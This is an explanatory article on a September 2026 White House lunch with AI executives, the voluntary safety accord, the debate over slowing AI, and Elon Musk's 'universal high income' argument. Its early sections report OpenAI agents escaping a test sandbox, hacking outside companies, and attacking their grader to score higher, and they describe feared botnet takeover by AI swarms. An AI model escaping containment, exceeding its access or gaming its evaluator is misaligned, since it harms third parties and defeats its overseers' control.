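# The White House AI event of 29 September 2026 and Elon Musk's prediction of an age of abundance

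## Why the White House called in the AI companies

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump hosted a lunch at the White House for the heads of the main American artificial intelligence (AI) companies. The same day he and six technology leaders signed an accord, a one-page set of voluntary safety commitments. He also signed an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use. At a press briefing outside the West Wing after the lunch, Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, said that AI and robots would most likely bring an "age of abundance" with a "universal high income".

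Musk contrasts that last phrase with universal basic income, which Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, describes as a regular cash payment large enough to provide a financial floor. Musk envisions something much bigger, with machines producing so much that everyone lives well. The administration now uses "super intelligence", in two words, as its name for everything US law defines as artificial intelligence, however modest. The one-word "superintelligence" is an older technical term for AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

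Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet, and the companies as fractured over safety. Throughout the summer, many of the people who build the most advanced models had asked the government to help them slow down, which Trump repeatedly refused to do in September.

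### What the models could do

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. In 2022 these models could barely write a coherent line of code. By June 2026 models were writing most of the code at the major AI companies, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They also worked as agents, meaning that a user could set a goal and leave the model to work towards it on a computer, sometimes alongside many copies of itself.

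Some of that code is used to build the next model, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that the loop had drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer. He argued that, if left unchecked, it could exceed people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems.

His other worry was an incident that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed on 21 July, in which its own agents escaped from a locked test environment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to try to score higher. These included Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack either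 company. Amodei adds that the agents behaved like a devoted collective, in which some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and that they tried to break into the "grader", the system that scored their work.

Amodei concedes that the economic damage was minimal and nobody was hurt, but he argues that this was lucky and depended on the agents being fairly weak. He thinks a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment (the same readiness to pursue ends its makers never intended) could do catastrophic harm. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He has an unusually good view of the technology, but his timing is a guess and could easily be wrong. His argument still holds if the danger arrives later, as long as AI capability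 keeps growing faster than the ability to control it.

Roytburg (2026) notes in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI, had disclosed safety incidents.

### From the July letter to the September essay

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all of them at companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By 2 August it had 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed.

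Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. This is a smaller request than the letter's title suggests. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, in equally conditional terms. Its statement, reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and offered help with work led by the US government.

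The companies would find it hard to slow down without the government because they faced what an Axios headline called a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that all of them ease off, but one that did so alone would fall behind its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was already moving towards the signatories' view. He said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and he later told a podcast that the industry might have to pace development so that society had time to "harden" around new capabilities.

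By September the request had changed from preparing for a slowdown to starting one. Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that an Anthropic employee had resigned and accused industry leaders of "gambling with our lives". Days after the resignation, on 12 September, Amodei published his 3,800-word essay, which states that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

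Amodei proposes to do this in three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit among the staff of some banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some of this coordination is legally difficult and will need government support.
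3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can, which raises the hard problem of verifying that the other side complies.

Pacing, in his sense, means that companies take enough time to make a model safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so. It does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thought a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers could learn little from them about those dangers. He likens studying the dangers in those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so an extra year or two would now be useful.

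The obvious objection is that Amodei had much to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that Amodei's concern, even if sincere, is a reason to stop entrusting him with so much power. This objection is strongest against arrangements in which companies set their own limits. It is weaker against outside evaluation with real access, though a company that chooses its own evaluators keeps some of the power Karpf worries about.

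### What Musk endorsed

"I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote on X, adding that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also backed Amodei's call. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed and called the fears overblown.

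Musk backed Amodei's essay on 12 September, the day it appeared. Murphy counts him with Altman and Amodei as one of three chief executives publicly calling for a global slowdown. Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow the rate at which models become more capable, which expressly allows training and research to continue. His endorsement did not bind him to anything, because the essay committed only Anthropic, and only to the first step.

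Seventeen days later Musk stood beside Trump and predicted abundance. The two positions are compatible, because one is about how fast to develop AI and the other is about where it will lead. Amodei himself opens the same essay by saying that AI could "create a world of abundance and empowerment". Musk's appearance with Trump was awkward, though, because Trump had by then dismissed the danger behind the call Musk had backed.

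### The administration's answer

Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, Basu writes, and a slowdown fits badly with that. After Amodei's essay, Trump called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" on his social network, Truth Social, and wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly, where he was already using the new name for AI, that international oversight was a "globalist scheme". He compared people who warn about AI to people who warn about global warming, and said he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution. In these remarks, all reported by Roytburg, Trump objects that restricting AI would hold back growth and accuses those who call for restrictions of bad faith, but he does not address the Hugging Face incident.

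The next day, Altman and Amodei spoke at a UN Security Council session on AI and international security, which France had organised. According to Swartz (2026), in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks*, they told the foreign ministers that the risks now demanded action by governments worldwide and that corporate self-regulation was not enough. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned of systems operating outside human control, a danger no country could contain alone.

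Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, answered for the United States. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reported that he rejected any attempt to build a globalist system for controlling superintelligence. He saw no grounds for pausing development or creating new structures of global governance, and said that countries should instead develop their own capacity to understand and use the technology. His position was not a reaction to Amodei, as he had told a summit in New Delhi in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

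China took a softer line at the same session and called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, and concluded that the White House stood alone. That conclusion may be a little strong, since Roytburg notes that China, like the United States, withheld its support when the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries urged binding safety measures before the General Assembly.

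At home, the administration intervened actively in the release of AI models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American firms may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), published by Lawfare, which covers law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice.

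Anthropic had already quarrelled with the Pentagon, which labelled it a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their companies to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. In his Truth Social post after Amodei's essay, Trump singled out Amodei by name and said the administration had tremendous "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies.

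So the government was willing to stop a particular company from releasing a particular model, but it objected to general rules, especially international ones. Amodei could therefore carry out only part of his plan. Anthropic could let evaluators in by itself, but setting limits shared between rival companies required Washington's help, and a global agreement required its participation.

### What voters wanted

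The executives came to lunch five weeks before the midterm elections. That same day, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71% of registered voters nationwide preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. "Stricter guardrails" is a loose phrase, so the result is much better evidence of which way voters lean than of which law they would accept.

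Other surveys had similar results. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from 22 September, found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation of AI. In early October, 64% of Americans told the AP-NORC Center that AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the day after the lunch, found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. That support is hard to reconcile with an accord under which the companies largely police themselves.

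In the same poll, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Amodei's essay lists misuse among the risks, but both its reasons for slowing down concern loss of control, so public support for rules is not quite support for his case.

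Pollsters disagreed about which party stood to benefit. Rasmussen Reports gave Democrats a significant advantage on AI, and in the Quinnipiac University Poll 42% of voters trusted Democrats more to handle it, against 29% for Republicans. A New York Times/Siena poll two weeks earlier had found a small Republican edge, which Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, called the party's only silver lining in that survey. Unsettled opinion may explain part of the difference between the polls. In the Quinnipiac poll, 16% of voters had no opinion on which party would handle AI better, compared with at most 6% on each of the other six issues. The president's party trailed by 12 points in the same poll's question on control of the House, so he had some reason to want a visible agreement on AI safety before November, although this motive is an inference.

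## The lunch: who came, what was discussed and in what order the day ran

News of the lunch came out five days in advance, when Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, Johnson and tech CEOs to meet on AI Sept. 29* that the president and Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson would meet technology executives. Pressure on Washington to regulate the frontier AI companies was already mounting, and OpenAI added to it. That weekend it disclosed that its agents had accessed three federal agencies' websites, according to *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. On Monday it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) of the Associated Press noted in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*.

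Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* that Trump had a private dinner with Amodei on the Sunday. Their relations had improved quickly since Trump's hostile post about Amodei earlier that month.

The White House called the occasion a "Meeting and Luncheon on Super Intelligence". King (2026), writing for the New York Post in *Trump's $1.8 trillion AI summit table*, gives its two aims as working out how America could outflank China and discussing what guardrails the technology needed. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported on the morning of the lunch, in *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*, that the administration already wanted to stay hands-off and rely on the industry's own expertise. They expected a flashy gathering with "few specifics on regulation".

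### How the day ran

| Washington time, 29 September | Event |
|---|---|
| Morning | Trump unveils America.gov, a website with an AI chatbot for government services |
| 12:35 pm | The lunch begins |
| During the meeting | Trump and six technology leaders sign the accord |
| About 2:35 pm | A livestream from the East Room of the White House begins |
| By 3:56 pm | Trump is speaking to reporters outside the West Wing |
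| Late afternoon or evening | Trump signs the renaming order |

The lunch began at 12:35 pm, according to the White House pool, the journalists who follow the president on behalf of the wider press, cited in RIA Novosti's *Трамп два часа обедал в Белом доме с разработчиками ИИ* (2026). The livestream began about two hours later, with Trump calling the meeting very good and productive. The recording runs for roughly 24 minutes, according to SmokingJoe (2026), a forum user who posted a summary of *President Trump Participates in a Meeting and Luncheon on Super Intelligence* at 3:39 pm, so Trump had finished in the East Room by then. The Associated Press placed him outside the West Wing at 3:56 pm, telling reporters about an accord that he and the executives had already signed. The accord therefore came before the press briefing at which Musk made his prediction.

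Reports differ on whether Trump signed the renaming order before or after Musk spoke, but the evidence points strongly to after. Trump said after the lunch that he would sign the order later that day, according to *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), which still described the signing as a plan when it appeared at 4:53 pm. *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (Hindustan Times, 2026), published at 10:41 pm Washington time, put the signing "hours after" the lunch. The exact hour is uncertain because neither article gives it.

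The sequence of events is easy to confuse because Trump had signed a different executive order that morning, requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the new America.gov website (Robles, 2026, *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door*). The White House also used the term "super intelligence" for AI in the lunch's title, hours before the renaming order existed.

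### The "Golden Age" event

The website launch was part of a separate event, which is easy to confuse with the lunch because the date and several of the names matched. On 24 September CBS News' *Trump to headline "Golden Age" event with top officials, tech executives* reported, from invitation materials, that Trump would speak in Washington the following Tuesday at an event featuring Musk and Huang.

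The lunch and the "Golden Age" celebration were separate events. Rugaber and colleagues describe the celebration as a daylong event at which Trump unveiled America.gov. Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, places the unveiling at the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium, whereas the lunch was at the White House. The Democratic National Committee also counted two events in a hostile press release that morning, *Trump Gathers World's Richest CEOs to Tout "Golden Age" Economy* (2026), and complained that Trump was appearing with or meeting technology billionaires for the fourth time in less than a week.

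It is less clear who ran the "Golden Age" event. Secretary of State Marco Rubio promoted online passport applications, and a photograph in New Vision's *Trump unveils AI chatbot for US government services* (2026) shows Mehmet Oz, who runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes, speaking at the launch. The prominence of administration officials suggests that the administration organised the day, but officials also speak at conferences organised by others.

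It is also unclear whether Musk spoke there. The invitation is weak evidence that he did, since speakers can drop out, and the Associated Press mentions only officials among those celebrating. If he did speak, he did so separately from the press briefing.

### Who was at the table

Isenstadt and Curi obtained the list of the 31 people who had accepted invitations. They named 19 executives and investors and ten officials, and the other two were Trump and Johnson.

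| Company or office | Guest |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman, president |
| Google | Sundar Pichai, chief executive |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella, chief executive |
| Tesla, SpaceX and the AI developer xAI | Elon Musk |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos, founder |
| Nvidia (chips) | Jensen Huang, chief executive |
| AMD (chips) | Lisa Su, chief executive |
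| Broadcom (chips) | Hock Tan, chief executive |
| Micron (memory chips) | Sanjay Mehrotra, chief executive |
| Palantir (data analysis) | Alex Karp, chief executive; Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer |
| Palo Alto Networks (cybersecurity) | Nikesh Arora, chief executive |
| ServiceNow (business software) | Bill McDermott, chief executive |
| Exiger (supply-chain software) | Brandon Rahbar Daniels, chief executive |
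| Craft Ventures (investment) | David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar" |
| Altimeter (investment) | Brad Gerstner, chief executive |
| Social Capital (investment) | Chamath Palihapitiya, founder |
| Presidency and vice-presidency | Donald Trump; JD Vance |
| House of Representatives | Mike Johnson, Speaker |
| White House staff | Susie Wiles, chief of staff; Richard Walters, deputy chief of staff; Will Scharf, counsel; Michael Kratsios, science adviser |
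| Treasury | Scott Bessent, secretary |
| Commerce | Howard Lutnick, secretary |
| NASA | Jared Isaacman, administrator |
| National cyber director | Sean Cairncross |
| Director of national intelligence | Jay Clayton |

The Hindustan Times figure of "nearly two dozen" Silicon Valley leaders is therefore slightly too high, and the "more than two dozen tech leaders" in Stanciuc's report on the lunch is accurate only if it includes officials. Accepting an invitation also shows only that a guest planned to attend. Press reports and photographs place at least twelve of the 19 business guests at the White House, including one from every company that signed the accord. The list is the main evidence that Daniels, Gerstner, McDermott, Mehrotra, Palihapitiya, Sankar and Tan attended.

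Sam Altman, the most conspicuous absentee, was in San Francisco for DevDay, OpenAI's annual conference, and Brockman took his place. Apple sent nobody. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was not on the published list either, so of the four leaders who had publicly favoured slowing down (Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk), only Amodei and Musk were on it. Seven of the 19 business guests ran chip companies or investment firms, which tend to earn more the faster AI grows. The list included no union, university or independent safety organisation. A group like this could agree on self-regulation fairly easily, and its agreement is poor evidence of what others would accept.

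Trump posted the seating chart on Truth Social. Huang sat on his right and Musk on his left. According to King, Vance and Johnson sat across the table, with Amodei near one end and Brockman roughly opposite Amodei. The seating does not seem to have followed the guests' attitudes to AI. Amodei, the best-known advocate of slowing down, sat far from Trump and the more sanguine Huang sat next to the president, but so did Musk, who had backed Amodei's call.

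### What they said about risk, jobs and data centres

Most of the conversation was private. Stanciuc reports that a chief executive who attended said Amodei raised safety concerns during the talks, but does not say how the others replied. The public remarks by Trump and the executives are better documented.

In the East Room, with the executives standing behind him, Trump described an "unbelievable feeling in this room" and said that they "want to do the right things". Outside the West Wing, he told reporters there was widespread agreement on self-regulation. He added that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that".

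That last remark is only partly right. Prosecutors and the FBI can pursue people who use AI to commit crimes, which may deter some of them, but they mostly act after the damage is done. The Hugging Face breach would also be a difficult case, since nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to attack anything and criminal liability usually depends on what a person intended.

Some of the executives sounded more worried than Trump. On his way in, Karp told CNBC that "we have to take responsibility for the dangers we're aware of". He also said the public would not accept separate rules for the technology industry, according to The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026).

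Huang said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." Amodei could have said the same, but they differ over who should check that AI is safe. Rugaber and colleagues note that Huang and Zuckerberg have stressed each company's responsibility for its own products, whereas Amodei wants outside evaluators placed inside the companies. The disagreement carried over to the accord, which Amodei signed but described to reporters as only "a start". Sacks wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

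Altman, who was elsewhere, told CNBC that day, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model." Basu recounts that midway through Altman's conference speech, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The timing was bad, because Trump was praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing" in Washington that day. If the report is right, OpenAI's staff spotted a problem and its management did not act on it, which is the sort of failure that outside supervision is supposed to catch.

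Jobs got much less attention. The New Indian Express lists workers being displaced among the fears that were leading voters to press Congress for curbs on AI. The Associated Press account of the day includes no remark about employment from Trump or any of the executives. Musk's prediction of a universal high income at least addressed the fear of displacement.

Trump also spoke about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Communities across the country were resisting them, with support from both parties. Trump said the executives had agreed to win people over by giving more money to local schools or taking steps to reduce energy costs. The public learned of this promise from Trump, who gave no amounts. He predicted that data centres were "going to be very popular" and warned that continued opposition would force companies to build them overseas.

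Trump described AI competition with China as a race with a winner, a loser and no second place. The two governments had agreed the week before, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump made clear he did not want to go much further. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said.

Johnson co-hosted the lunch and, according to some reports, was also at the press briefing. Stanciuc reports that he took much the same view as Trump, that the United States should neither suspend AI development nor regulate it too heavily. His view matters more than those of most other guests because a binding federal law on AI would have to pass the House, where he, as Speaker, has great influence over what comes to a vote.

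### How Musk came back

Musk had missed a similar event a year earlier. On 4 September 2025, Trump hosted a dinner for technology executives in the State Dining Room after bad weather ruled out the Rose Garden. Fortune (2025) counted 33 attendees, 13 of them billionaires. At least seven people on the 2026 list had attended that dinner, including Zuckerberg, Pichai, Nadella and Brockman.

The dinner was mostly about money. Price and Megerian (2025), in *Trump hosts top tech CEOs, not including Elon Musk*, report that Trump went round the table asking how much each company was investing in the United States. Zuckerberg and Apple's Tim Cook each said $600 billion, Pichai said $250 billion, and Nadella said up to $80 billion a year. By 2026 Trump was also asking the companies for a public commitment on safety and help in calming the towns where they wanted to build.

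Musk had been a close ally of Trump and had led the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting effort, before the two fell out in public earlier in 2025. *Trump Hosts Zuckerberg, Cook, More at White House Dinner* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Musk was not on the guest list for the dinner, though he said he had been invited, so he may have declined. Altman, one of his main rivals in AI, attended. Huang did not, reportedly because he prefers to meet people one to one. At the 2026 lunch, Musk and Huang sat on either side of the president, and Altman was absent.

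One cause of the quarrel had been resolved by September 2026, when Isaacman, an associate of Musk, was on the guest list as NASA's administrator. Trump had earlier nominated him to run the agency, then withdrew the nomination around the time of the break, calling him "totally a Democrat". Trump cited the withdrawal as one reason Musk was upset with him, according to an Associated Press report carried by the radio station WZID. The choice of administrator also mattered to Musk's business, since NASA is a major customer of SpaceX.

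Musk and the administration were also appearing together again before the lunch. At the end of August, Benzinga's *Musk, Altman, Huang All Set to Speak at US-Hosted G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) reported that Musk would address a ministerial meeting of the G20 group of large economies by video on 1 September. The United States was hosting, and Sacks was due to speak in the same session. The invitation and Musk's later seat next to Trump are good evidence that the two men had a working relationship again, but much weaker evidence that they agreed about AI, since they had responded so differently to Amodei's essay.

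## What Musk said and the argument behind it

After the lunch, Trump took questions in the White House driveway with a group of the executives around him. The Daily Beast's *Trump Cuts Off Female Reporter to Rant About 'Renaming' AI* (2026) calls it a surprise appearance. The briefing lasted about 32 minutes, and Trump talked for 18 of them, according to Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026), a timed transcript. Musk spoke for 94 seconds, more than any of the other six executives who spoke. Zuckerberg spoke for slightly less time than Musk, and Amodei spoke for 36 seconds.

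Musk's remarks come to 294 words. Mark (2026), in *Elon wants f**king socialism*, reproduces about 205 of them from a clip that the commentator Nick Sortor shared on X. Mark's post oddly puts a hostile headline above Sortor's admiring comments. It leaves out Musk's opening words and a reporter's interruption, but both appear in Stanciuc (2026), *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*.

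### His remarks in order

Musk began by praising "the positive benefits of AI, or SI, pardon me". SI stands for super intelligence. IBTimes UK ran an article on the correction, *Elon Musk Corrects Himself From AI to SI* (2026). Trump had already told a reporter, "It's not AI, it's SI," when the reporter asked who should be accountable if an AI agent committed a crime such as hacking.

The new name makes one of Musk's later sentences ambiguous. He spoke of a time "when you have robots and you have superintelligence", and "superintelligence" sounds the same as the administration's "super intelligence". The administration's term includes every chatbot already in use, and these chatbots have not given everyone excellent medical care. Musk's sentence therefore makes sense only if he meant the older, one-word term, so his prediction depends on machines much stronger than those available when he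 spoke.

Musk then said that "by far the most likely outcome" was an "age of abundance", in which people would have "universal high income" rather than just universal basic income.

Musk then turned to medicine. Trump had raised the subject earlier, when a reporter asked him what a bad actor could do with the technology and he talked instead about the medical solutions a good actor could find. Musk went further, saying that with robots and superintelligence, "everyone in the world can have better medical care than anyone here, including me". Musk is one of the richest people alive, so he was promising everyone better care than money can now buy, including people in countries whose health systems lack basic equipment.

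"Not if they haven't got a job," a reporter called back. Many Americans get their health insurance through an employer, so losing a job can mean losing access to care. The reporter was objecting that some people would be unable to pay for the medicine, and did not dispute that it would be good.

Musk answered, "Well, jobs are going to change. Jobs have always changed." He gave the example of human computers, the clerks who once did calculations by hand, and predicted "an evolution of roles". He cited Trump's point that unemployment had not increased and said there was "tremendous demand for people". He ended by repeating that the most likely outcome was "incredibly beneficial" and a future people would want.

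This was a reply to the fear that work will disappear, but it did not explain how someone who had lost their job would pay a doctor.

### Where press accounts depart from his words

Several reports paraphrased Musk loosely. *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* (Kanchwala, 2026) wrongly placed him indoors, which is harmless. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Everyone Rich and Provide Better Healthcare* (Puri, 2026) made a more serious change by attributing to him a warning about who would benefit.

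| Account | Paraphrase | What Musk said |
|---|---|---|
| Stanciuc | "Being in front of a computer" used to be a job | "Being a computer used to be a job" |
| Kanchwala | Better care than "anyone in the room" has | Better care than "anyone here", said outdoors |
| Hilotin | Human computers worked on bank interest and scientific calculations | He mentions only bank interest |
| Puri | Musk "warns" that fair distribution of the benefits is uncertain | No such warning in the words that Mark and Stanciuc quote |

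The example no longer works in Stanciuc's version, because many people still work in front of a computer. Puri's version matters most, because if Musk had warned that the gains might not reach everyone, he would have acknowledged the main gap in his argument.

Mark's headline wrongly accuses Musk of wanting socialism. In the text below it, Musk predicts that everyone will be well off but does not call for any government action, such as a tax, payment or public programme.

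### The argument

At the press briefing Musk gave his conclusion with very little of the reasoning. He has explained more of it elsewhere, and the full argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI and robots become able to do most of the work that people do now.
2. Robots also build more robots, so the number of machine workers can grow very fast.
3. Output rises enormously.
4. Goods and services become cheap to make, so prices fall.
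5. Everyone can therefore have a high standard of living.

Robots are essential to this argument. In an interview excerpt published by Gigafact, Musk says that AI without a body can at most do what a person does at a computer. That includes a lot of office work, but not building houses or looking after patients. He expects robots to remove this limit. He calls Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing, "the infinite money glitch" because Optimus robots can make more of themselves.

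He put the step from robots to output as a formula in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. According to Akram (2026), in *Elon Musk at Davos 2026*, he suggested that one could calculate economic output by multiplying the number of robots by the average productivity of a robot:

*output = number of robots × average output per robot*

The supply of human workers limits output today, and a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate. Robots that build robots would not have this delay. If, for illustration, each robot could build one more every year, a thousand robots would become about a million in ten years, and output would grow a thousandfold even if no robot got better at its job.

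Robots need metal, chips, factory space and electricity, and in practice the scarcest of these would limit growth first. Musk accepts that electricity is a limit, and said at Davos that companies would very soon be making "more chips than we can turn on". The formula therefore describes what could happen once energy and materials are plentiful, which is a large assumption in addition to the one about the robots themselves.

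The fall in prices also depends on several companies competing to sell the same thing. If one company had the only capable robots, it could charge slightly less than human workers cost and keep the rest as profit. Output would still rise, but much of the benefit would go to the company's owners.

### The step he left out

Even if the first four steps are right, the fifth does not follow, because they are about how much an economy can produce and the fifth is about what each person gets. Musk needs another step to explain how people without wages or capital would get a claim on what the machines produce.

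Most adults now get their income by working. Some people also own capital, such as shares or property, and others depend on relatives or state payments. If machines did most of the work, many people who now live on wages would lose them. The owners of the machines would still have an income, but people with only their labour to sell would struggle, however much the machines produced.

Falling prices help only people who have some money. If prices fell by 90%, an income of $20,000 would buy what $200,000 buys today, but someone with no money still couldn't buy anything.

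This gap also makes universal high income different from universal basic income. A basic income is a policy, so people can debate its amount and the taxes needed to fund it, while Musk's phrase describes a result without specifying who would pay whom. That result could in principle come from a very generous basic income, shares in robot companies given to every citizen, or free public services. Musk chose none of these at the press briefing.

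One possible answer is that people will hardly need money. Hilotin reports that Musk has suggested money could become less important if machines can make one more unit of most things at very little cost. This is plausible for some services. Once a company has built a good medical AI, answering one more patient's question costs very little, so it might offer the service free. Surgery is harder to provide this cheaply, because each operation takes up a robot's time and requires drugs and equipment. Housing in a popular city is harder still, because robots cannot make more land there. People would still need some way to decide who gets scarce things, and money is the usual one.

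His answer to the reporter suggests a different solution, in which people keep working and receive a share of the output through their wages. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If businesses still need many human workers, the supply of workers still limits at least part of the economy, and it is less clear why output should explode. Output can explode if machines do nearly everything, but then wages cannot distribute it widely.

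The two pictures could both be right at different times. Hilotin takes Musk to mean that demand for human labour could stay strong during the transition, with the larger change coming later. This is a reasonable reading, although Musk spoke about demand in the present tense. But it only postpones the reporter's problem, because people would still need another source of income once machines took over most jobs.

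Strong demand for workers in 2026 is also weak support for the prediction. It suggests that machines cannot yet replace most people, or that employers have not yet used them to do so. It is little evidence of what would happen in an economy where machines had replaced most workers.

### The human computers

Before electronic machines, "computer" was a job title. Banks, observatories and government offices employed clerks to do long calculations by hand, often in teams that divided the work. Musk described buildings full of these clerks calculating bank interest, and said he did not think anyone was "pining to go back".

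He is right about that, and the example shows that an entire occupation can vanish without leaving a permanent mass of unemployed people. It is weaker evidence about the future he predicts. The electronic computer took over one narrow task, and people could move to the many jobs it could not do. Musk expects AI and robots to do most kinds of work, so displaced workers would have far fewer jobs to move to.

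Musk himself has used the same example to show how thoroughly a machine can replace people, whereas at the White House it illustrated why nobody should worry about that. In an interview quoted in Rude Vulture's *Elon Musk On AI Replacing Jobs*, he compared AI's effect on employment to the way a single laptop now does the work of buildings full of human computers. He expected companies that were entirely AI to "demolish" their competitors, and said AI was already close to being able to replace half of all jobs.

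### How the idea developed

Musk has been making this prediction since at least November 2023, when he told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that AI could produce an "age of abundance" with universal high income instead of universal basic income. Kanchwala, who places the remark at the UK's AI Safety Summit, notes that Musk did not explain how the two kinds of income differed. The phrases "age of abundance" and "universal high income" both made headlines nearly three years later, in September 2026.

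Musk described the economic effects he expected at Davos on 22 January 2026, in a conversation with Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock. He said that nearly free AI and robots everywhere would cause "an explosion in the global economy". He called AI and robotics the "pathway to abundance", argued that they could eliminate poverty, and expected robots to care for ageing populations. When Fink asked about human purpose in a world with more robots than people, Musk replied that there could not be "amazing abundance for all" while some people still had to work. On this view, abundance makes work optional for everyone, which is a much larger change than an evolution of roles.

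Musk discussed the transition in a 2026 conversation with Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE competitions. Hilotin reports that Musk expected companies built around AI to outcompete the rest, and that he advised young people to get the broadest education they could. The interview in Rude Vulture contains the same argument about companies and may well be the same conversation. In it, Musk said he was worried about the next three to seven years, which would be "bumpy", and that "you will have universal high income and social unrest simultaneously".

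That is a strange combination, since people with high incomes have less reason to riot. Perhaps he meant that people would resent losing their occupations even if they were comfortable, or that the money would reach some of them much later than others, which is the distribution problem again.

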